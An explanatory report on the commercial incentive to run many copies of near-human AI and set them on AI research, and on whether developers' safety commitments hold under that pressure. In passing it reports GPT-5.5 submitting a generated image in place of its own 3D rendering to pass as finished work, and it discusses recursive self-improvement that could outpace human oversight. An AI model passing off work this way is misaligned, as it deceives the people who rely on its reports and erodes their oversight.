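# Commercial pressure to copy and improve near-human AI, and whether safety commitments survive it

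## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them. These companies, known as frontier developers, have publicly promised to set aside computing power for safety research, to test models before releasing them and, in some cases, to stop if a model turned out too dangerous to handle. Many of the promises date from 2023, when AI systems could do much less paid work than they can now.

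This report asks what a developer gains financially by running many copies of a system that works about as well as a skilled employee, and by using those copies to build a better system. It also asks whether the safety commitments that developers made before the money arrived still hold afterwards. The questions belong together because the more a developer can earn from the system, the more it loses by keeping a commitment that slows it down. For example, a rule that delays every release by a month costs far more when customers are waiting to replace employees with the product than when the product earns almost nothing.

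### How a developer makes, runs and sells a model

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights, and a language model begins with random ones. Computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, adjust the weights to make the real word slightly more likely, and repeat this across an enormous body of writing. Later rounds reward the model for finishing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. Training takes a large amount of computation, called training compute, which the developer needs only once for each model. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the training run for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which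 AI runs) at a site in Texas.

A trained model's weights are stored in a file. To run the model, a company loads the file onto a group of chips and sends it requests. Each running instance is a copy, and the computation it uses while working is inference compute. Copies are exact. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists this among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence. An operator can duplicate a system's memory as well as its code, start more copies when demand rises and halt them later without losing anything. A law firm that wants a second experienced tax lawyer has to find one, whereas a developer needs only free chips to run another copy, so the supply of chips limits the number of copies.

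A frontier developer sells the work of these copies. OpenAI offers Astra through monthly ChatGPT subscriptions, business plans, and an interface that lets programmers build the model into their own products and pay by use. OpenAI keeps the weights to itself, but some other developers, several of them Chinese, publish theirs, so anyone with enough chips can run copies.

In an example with invented figures, a small firm pays a bookkeeper $200 to reconcile a month's accounts. A copy of an AI does the same job for $5 of computing, and an accountant spends $40 worth of time checking the result. The copy gets it wrong one month in ten, and the firm then pays the bookkeeper to do the job, which adds an average of $20 a month. If the firm pays only for the computing, its monthly cost falls from $200 to $65. The developer could charge up to $140 before the bookkeeper became the less expensive option,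 though competition from other developers would push that price down. If a thousand firms want the same service, the developer runs a thousand copies without training a new model.

### Near-human AGI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many definitions. Near-human AGI here means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a skilled person can do at a computer, at roughly that person's level. This bar is lower than the one in OpenAI's charter ("autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work") and somewhat higher than the one set by Genewein and colleagues, who require the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The definition excludes physical work and doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

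Whether any system of late 2026 qualifies is in dispute, largely because people define AGI differently and have no agreed test for it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI "has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. Astra had nearly solved the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that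 AGI came with the first large language models, which were general even though they were not very good. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude in November, Marcus (2026) objected in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months.

The test closest to the definition above comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Its staff gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)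 found that their successors also fell short of the employee standard. One organisation's work is a narrow sample, but on this evidence near-human AGI had not quite arrived.

### When a copy pays for itself

Very little money depends on whether a system is called AGI. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft attached contractual consequences to the term, but *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports Brockman's remark that it no longer has any. The incentive to run copies begins long before a system earns the label, and it arises job by job, when a copy does paid work for less than a person costs.

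The bookkeeping example gives the condition. Let *w* be what a person costs for a task, *c* the cost of running a copy on it, *h* the cost of having someone check the result, and *p* the chance that the result is acceptable. If a person redoes the failures, the buyer pays *c* + *h* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and this is less than *w* whenever

*c* + *h* < *p* × *w*.

For the firm above, the left side of the inequality was $45 and the right side was $180. The inequality can hold even if a copy does not match a person at every task. A system that fails often can still be worth running if it is cheap and its failures are easy to spot.

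The left-hand side is already tiny for routine office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of 2026, completed 97.7% of them at about 36 cents a task, while the best agent of 2024 had completed 43%. Claude Fable 5 also did something harmful in about 13 tasks (1.9%). The test counts sending an email to the wrong person as harmful. A business that wants to avoid such emails has to pay for checking, which may well cost more than the computing.

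Whole commissions are a harder case. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports, where the best system had managed 2.5% less than eight months earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average. So *p* × *w* comes to about $95. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. A client who handed it every job could therefore lose money even before paying anyone to check, while a client who could tell in advance which jobs suited it would save at least $450 on each, less the checking.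 (The sum assumes that the projects Fable 5 completes are worth about as much as the rest. That may be wrong, although its success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer.)

The cost of checking an AI's work is hard to reduce. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI judge put GPT-5.5's pass rate at 17.9%, when the true rate was 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, and a reviewer had to open the 3D model to notice. *Work Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that do office work, notes that two agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human oversight, so the cost of running a model is a poor guide to what it saves.

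Computing costs, by contrast, are falling fast. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, $150 of computing would cost less than $10 in two years. The client who hands over every freelance project would then come out ahead if checking costs less than about $85. They add that more advanced models may need much more computing, in which case costs would fall more slowly for the most demanding work.

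Some buyers think AI is already near-human. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the industry newsletter Latent.Space, whose writers had early access to the model, described it as an AI engineer for hire at under $6 an hour. In the first half of 2026, companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI, according to a Challenger, Gray & Christmas count cited in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That figure could overstate AI's effect, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

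The incentive therefore already exists for some of the work people do at computers, so what developers did in 2026 bears directly on the question, whatever one calls Astra. Near-human AGI would extend the same incentive to most computer work, so the pressure of 2026 is probably weaker than the pressure to come. Developers who broke a promise in 2026 would probably have broken it later anyway, but those who kept one may still break it under stronger pressure.

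### Five kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to spend resources on safety, follow a procedure, or stop under stated conditions. Some commitments also rest on the company's structure or on law. These five kinds are worth separating because they cost different amounts and fail in different ways.

Some safety commitments reserve money or computing power. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team. Such a commitment competes with sales from the first day, because a chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers at the same time.

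A commitment to a procedure obliges the developer to take certain steps, usually before release. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

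A developer that commits to a conditional stop, such as the pause Anthropic pledged in 2023, loses nothing until the condition is met. It may then have to give up its next product.

Corporate structure affects who makes a company's decisions, or what those people have to consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

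Someone outside the company can enforce a legal duty. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they do not.

### Five things that can happen to a commitment

A promise can weaken in different ways, and critics tend to obscure these important differences by calling any weakened promise broken. The table uses an imaginary developer that has promised four weeks of testing before every release.

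| Outcome | What the developer does | The four-week promise |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Does what it promised | Tests for four weeks, then releases |
| Left unfunded | Lets the promise stand but does not supply the people, money or computing power it needs | Leaves the rule on its website and hires no testers |
| Openly narrowed | Publishes a weaker version, then acts within it | Announces that two weeks will do from now on |
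| Dropped | Withdraws the promise altogether, with or without an announcement | Deletes the rule |
| Broken | Acts against the promise while it is still in force | Releases after one week with the four-week rule still standing |

The order of events decides some cases. A developer that cuts the rule to one week before releasing a model has narrowed its promise, while one that edits the rule after the release has broken it. The public gets an equally untested model either way, so the categories describe how a developer treated its promise, not the effect on safety. One outcome can also lead to another, as when the developer with no testers breaks its rule on the day it ships. Telling a deep narrowing from a drop takes judgement, but "dropped" is fairer when the remaining text would no longer delay anything the original would have delayed. A conditional stop whose condition has never been met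 has no outcome yet.

### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

Developers change promises for reasons that have nothing to do with money. A test designed for a chatbot may reveal little about a system that operates a computer for hours. Research may show that a danger was smaller than it looked, or that it lay somewhere else. A new law may make a voluntary rule redundant. An outsider who has only the old and new texts cannot tell whether the developer made the change for one of these reasons or to ship sooner.

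Timing is weak evidence that commercial pressure caused a policy change, because almost any change now falls close to some company's launch. In the week of Astra's release, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced new models. The evidence is stronger when a company keeps a safeguard for years and then drops it in the month it would first have delayed a product.

Internal documents are better evidence because they record what the decision-makers considered. They usually become public through lawsuits, official inquiries or departing employees, so they are incomplete and often come from someone with a grievance.

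A company's own reasons deserve most weight when they are unflattering. A developer that says it cannot hold back while its rivals go ahead is acknowledging competitive pressure. Some safety frameworks acknowledge it in advance with a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. Even this pressure is not purely commercial, because a careful developer's pause might leave the world no safer if a less careful rival would take the lead. The developer's managers may sincerely believe this while also wanting the revenue.

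Rival developers are a rough comparison group. If several weaken similar promises within a few months, a shared cause is likely, and the market they compete in is an obvious candidate. But money alone cannot explain why a developer gave up a promise that a poorer competitor kept.

Kept promises need the same scrutiny, because a promise that was easy to keep is weak evidence that a company will resist pressure. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it saw that the model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. This postponed sales of its best model in a crowded market, so the delay is stronger evidence than a test that finished on schedule.

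## Why a working system is copied as widely as computing allows

A developer can earn only a little from one copy of a system that does a firm's bookkeeping for less than a bookkeeper costs. It can earn more by running more copies at once. Developers of language models start with an advantage, because the computing needed to build a model is enough to run a great many copies of it.

### How many copies a training budget would run

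Let *N* be the number of weights in a model and *D* the number of tokens in its training text. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and language models read and write in tokens.) To process one token, a computer uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2*N* operations per token. Training costs more. The computer first processes the token in the ordinary way, for 2*N* operations, and then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4*N* more. Training on *D* tokens therefore costs about 6*ND* operations, and the same computing spent on running the model would pay for

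6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

For a given amount of training text, the ratio of the computing needed to train a model to the computing needed to run it doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computing both to train and to run.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as running the model, so the same amount of computing would let a trained model generate about 45 trillion tokens. A copy that produces 40 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types, would generate about 1.26 billion tokens in a year of running continuously. The computing used for training could therefore run about 36,000 copies for a year. A full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so these copies would work as many hours as about 160,000 employees.

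The formula is rough and probably overestimates the number of copies. During training the text already exists, so the chips can process a long passage at once. A running copy has to produce its tokens one after another, which uses the chips less efficiently. In 2024 OpenAI charged about three times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and Anthropic about five times as much. If those prices reflected costs, the same money would run about 10,000 copies.

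### Why published estimates are so much larger

A figure of 1.2 million copies circulated in 2024, and one of several hundred million in 2022. Neither contradicts the arithmetic above.

The figure of 1.2 million copies comes from counting chips. Meta used a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s for Llama 3. One H100 can generate roughly 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-weight version of the model, which is enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second, so the cluster could run 50 × 24,000, or 1.2 million, copies at once. They would produce 45 trillion tokens in about 11 days, the same amount that 36,000 copies would produce in a year. A developer that still has the whole cluster after training can therefore run 1.2 million copies all year, while one that can pay only for as much computing as training used can run 36,000.

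Memory may further limit how many copies the cluster can run. Each copy keeps a working record of what it has read and written during its current task, and this record has to fit in the chips' memory along with the weights. Copies can share the weights, but each needs a mostly separate record. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if a long task needs a 10-gigabyte record, each chip can hold at most eight copies, even without counting the weights. The whole cluster could then hold fewer than 200,000. Copies that answer short questions need much smaller records, but near-human AGI would be most valuable on long jobs, and 1.2 million copies is probably too high an estimate for those.

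The estimate of several hundred million copies rests on a guess about a system arriving around 2036, which would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used to train it could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. At 40 tokens a second, such a system would have about 1.25 trillion weights, and 10³⁰ operations would train it on some 130 quadrillion tokens, nearly 9,000 times as many as Llama 3. The difference in training tokens accounts for the entire gap between 36,000 copies and 300 million.

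People have written far fewer than 130 quadrillion tokens, so training on that scale would have to consist mostly of practice, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Genewein and colleagues think that data a model generates for itself may well overcome a shortage of text, so the larger figure isn't absurd. Practice also raises the number of copies that could run on the computing power used for training, because the developer uses 2*N* operations to generate each practice token and another 6*N* to learn from it. For a model trained mainly on existing text, though, tens of thousands of copies is the better estimate.

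A further objection to all these estimates is that a developer that has spent 99% of its money on training can't spend the same amount again on running copies. But the people who funded a system that might not work would probably put up the same amount again for one that does. If they won't, the developer can start with a few copies and add more as computing gets cheaper.

### From a thousand copies to a hundred million

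Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three annual trends: a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in computing hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a developer that could run only 1,000 copies at launch could run 100 million after waiting five years.

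Much of this growth depends on rising spending. If spending stayed flat, the fourfold yearly fall in running costs would multiply the copies by only about 1,000 over five years. The 1,000 copies would become about a million, still a large workforce for one company. The remaining hundredfold increase comes from larger budgets.

The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps running the same system. The developer may instead switch to a larger model that costs more to run, or use the new computing for research. Either choice would leave fewer copies for customers, but the developer would make it only if it expected the result to be worth more than the copies it gave up.

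### Contracts that make idle chips expensive

A near-human system would cost a great deal to build and little to run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $5 billion on training, and that each copy then earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour in computing. At $8 an hour per copy, the developer needs 625 million copy-hours to recover the training cost, or about 71,000 copies running for a year. Every copy-hour after that adds $8 of profit with no further training cost, so the developer has reason to keep adding copies until it runs out of chips or customers.

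The same applies to specialist training. Genewein and colleagues describe giving one instance many lifetimes of simulated experience in a speciality before copying it, so the operator pays for the training once.

Anthropic's accounts give a sense of the real proportions. The company published them in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, in October, and added third-quarter results a week later. As Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported, computing to serve customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue was $16.3 billion. A dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in nearly seven. Computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion. (The two amounts come to slightly more than the company's quarterly accounts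 seem to allow, so the split is approximate.)

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that for each dollar Anthropic spent on computing of all kinds, it earned 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and just over $2 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew so fast that the company briefly made an operating profit.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
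| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic's loss in the third quarter is consistent with copies still being profitable. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation, which includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, the company would have made a profit. The other cause was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Anthropic evidently expected more copies, or more research, to be worth the extra cost.

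Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The November amendment put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Some press reports give lower totals because they leave out chip leases or agreements signed later. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026), a note for investors, adds that $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September and nearly half the total before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion is under agreements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions.

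A full year of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bill, leaving nothing for salaries. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, in June they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work they had not yet received. The company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

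Tully counted $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the October filing, and Anthropic has to pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Leaving the chips idle would save almost nothing and forgo whatever the copies would have earned. A safety rule that keeps copies off the market therefore becomes more expensive once a developer has signed such agreements.

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's computing bill twice. Its share sale then closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). A few weeks' delay for safety testing would not endanger the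 company, but a pause that drove away most of its customers might, since its computing bills average about $100 billion a year until the end of 2030.

OpenAI's financial position in 2025 was weaker. Its audited accounts, made public through the press, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, and nearly half of its costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Comparing these figures with Anthropic's 2026 results is unfair, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic was also spending more on computing than it earned. But a company with losses that large has to sell much more work or keep finding investors.

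### What limits the number of copies

The chips that trained one model may already be in use training the next. Anthropic's research spending suggests that this seriously limits copying. If Kahn's figures are even roughly right, more of the company's computing went into future models than into serving customers. A developer in this position still wants copies, but it expects to earn more by using the chips for research, and copies do some of that research.

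A copy gets less done when it reasons at length. Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those tokens cost as much as any others. At 40 tokens a second, a copy writes a 2,000-token memo in 50 seconds. If it first writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, the memo takes 84 minutes and costs about a hundred times as much. In the previous section's inequality, this raises *c* and should also raise *p*, the chance of an acceptable result. The extra reasoning may well be worth buying for a $600 freelance project, but it could wipe out the saving on a job worth a couple of dollars.

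Chips, and the data centres and electricity they need, are scarce. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the market for computing "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors, and they could put their own AI products first. Anthropic has responded by signing deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029 and arranging data centres of its own. Scarcity limits how many copies can run at once. It also makes each copy more expensive, but a developer that pays a premium for rushed capacity clearly has uses for more chips than it can get.

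More copies don't always get more done, either. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the study by Genewein and colleagues, identifies three bottlenecks on the way to more capable systems: a shortage of training data, the slow pace of real-world experiments, and the difficulty of discovering new concepts from raw data. None of these prevents an operator from starting another thousand copies, but if a laboratory test takes a week, a thousand copies waiting for the result are worth little more than one. Such delays weaken the incentive to copy far more in experimental science than in bookkeeping or programming, where a copy can finish most of the job at a computer.

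### What could remove the incentive

Customers may be slow to use the copies, even when they would save money, because firms have to reorganise their work, train staff to check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Anthropic's figures show little sign of this so far. Tully and Rijo report that the number of customers bringing in more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. These customers may be unusually willing, and courts or hospitals could take much longer. Without enough buyers, a developer would have no commercial reason to run more copies for customers. If it had already signed for the chips, it would have good reason to cut its prices or use the copies for its own research.

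Price cuts are the more serious threat to profit. If several developers sell copies that do a job equally well, each can win customers by charging slightly less, until the price is close to the cost of running a copy and nobody recovers the cost of training. Genewein and colleagues expect suppliers of today's AI abilities to become interchangeable in roughly this way. They cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and another in which it fell thirteenfold. Both declines are faster than the fourfold annual fall they estimate for the underlying computing cost.

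The hypothetical copy earns $10 an hour and costs $2 to run. If its price falls fivefold a year and its running cost fourfold, after two years it earns 40 cents an hour and costs 12.5 cents. The developer then needs about 29 times as many copy-hours to recover the same $5 billion. If the price instead falls thirteenfold a year, the copy loses money by the end of the second year. The effect of price cuts on Anthropic has been much milder. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue.

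Even severe price competition need not reduce the number of copies. Suppose a developer owes $1 million for a month of computing that it can't cancel, and competition lets it charge only $600,000 for the copies' work. It loses $400,000 by running the copies and $1 million by leaving the chips idle, so it runs them. If it goes bankrupt, someone else will probably buy or rent the chips and face much the same choice. Running a copy is worthwhile as long as the job brings in more than the additional cost of doing it, which is close to zero for chips under a fixed contract.

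Competition can remove the reason to spend billions on another model that is no better than its rivals. Prices fall for a given level of ability, so a developer can escape the decline for a while by selling something its rivals can't yet match.

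## Why the copies are set to work on better AI

A developer that wants to stay ahead of falling prices has to keep producing better models. Until recently, only its own researchers could do this. Now copies of a capable model can do part of that work. They write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and try again. Using AI systems to design, test and build better AI systems is called automated AI research.

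A developer has unusually strong reasons to use copies of its own AI. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a copy that takes over some of their work saves a lot of money. Much of that work is programming, and programs can be tested automatically, which keeps down the cost of checking. The developer also pays no mark-up on the computing, and its staff can use a new model before customers can.

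### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic is the best-documented case. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, and that its system for storing and merging code could no longer handle the volume. Seven people designed a replacement, and Claude helped build it.

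*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

A lab can produce much more code and run agents for many more hours without getting a better model any sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had made improvement about 1.8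 times as fast. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the rise in code, so writing code was probably not the main thing holding research back.

The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. METR did see convincing evidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came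 from extra computing for agents and experiments.

Even a solid doubling would not show a feedback loop, in which each better model speeds up work on the next and the pace keeps rising. One researcher told METR about experiments that nobody used to attempt because each took a day or two to program, and that now take almost no time to program with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. A tool like that could double the pace of research without causing any further acceleration. METR thinks a lasting change of pace is more plausible than a single jump. It saw no clear sign of continuing acceleration in its benchmark index, although some of the redacted evidence made it seem more likely.

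Some small loops do exist. In an experiment that Zinner describes, researchers gave a small model extra prompts and tools on tasks it had failed, then trained it on the successful attempts. Its success rate without the extra help rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after standard training. The training had therefore built some of the benefit of the prompts and tools into the model itself.

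### What Anthropic told investors

In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic uses the phrase for a future stage when agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. This is more commonly called recursive self-improvement.

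The claim about rivals is only moderate evidence of how Anthropic's managers think, because it comes from a prospectus. Investors may pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself, so Anthropic has a reason to talk up that prospect. It also has to warn investors about whatever could go wrong, and lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

Anthropic's unflattering admissions carry more weight. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it kept the admission and announced that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Acceleration is hard to identify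 in time because benchmark results reveal it only after the research behind them is over.

The November amendment also warned that AI-assisted research could improve models faster than the company can develop and test safeguards for them. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report with long translated extracts, says that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of the process.

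That is a statement of intent, and it does not define how much supervision counts as effective. Anthropic warned in the same filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the work. If employees already lack the time to read what their agents produce, a person could approve every step of building the next model while understanding few of them.

### When self-improvement speeds up

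Whether a loop accelerates or fades depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* is the number of times it doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency, but efficiency less than doubles if *r* is below 1.

Now suppose that copies do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research in a day. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one did. The time it takes is therefore the time for the last doubling multiplied by

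2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

In the table, the first doubling takes six months, an invented figure. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
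| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |

A modest difference in *r* changes the timescale from a few years to a working lifetime. Taken literally, the bottom row leads to infinite efficiency after a little over four and a half years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 as researchers use up the available improvements, but the formula doesn't show when. Overall progress could still be fast with *r* below 1, because developers also keep buying chips.

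To estimate *r*, researchers need a field with a record of both effort and results. Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of people working on computer vision with the fall in the computing needed to reach a given accuracy, and estimated *r* at about 1.4. A similar analysis of the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteers log each change they test, gave about 0.8. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, adjusted the computer vision figure. They raised it because better software makes each copy more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

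At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and at the top, about 40% less time. The range is so wide partly because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together, making it hard to tell which produced the results. The figures also come from research done by humans. These data leave *r* far too uncertain to support a confident claim that self-improvement will or won't accelerate.

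### Whether experiments hold the research back

Research takes chips as well as copies, but the formula counts only the copies. An idea for a better training method is worth little until someone trains a model with it, which requires chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of the computing it bought for research in 2024 on experiments and similar work, and only a minority on the final training of the models it released. A million copies with good ideas might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

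A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. Let research effort be the product of copies^(1 − *a*) and experiments^*a*, where *a* is the weight of experiments. If software efficiency doubles and the number of experiments stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of only 2^(1 − *a*), and the time for each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r* − 1 + *a*). With *r* at 1.2, research accelerates only if *a* is below one sixth. With *a* at 0.4, each doubling takes about 18% longer than the last. (The Forethought estimate already includes some allowance for experiments, so applying the full correction to it would count part of the problem twice.)

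Better software can loosen this limit, however. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, the same chips can run twice as many, and if all experiments shrink this way, the original formula applies again. But the most important experiments may be those at the scale of the newest models, and those experiments keep growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect in 2025 with about a decade of data on four developers. In one version of their analysis, more research labour could largely make up for a shortage of computing, but it could hardly do so at all in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

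A lab can also get more from its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the work for every model, so programming skill gave no advantage. Each run ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours by the clock. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the models were judged against the best human attempt on each task.

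Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, reached the experts' level with 2.3 times their efficiency, so it would have needed about 17 chip-hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If *a* is 0.4, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment would speed up research by about 40%.

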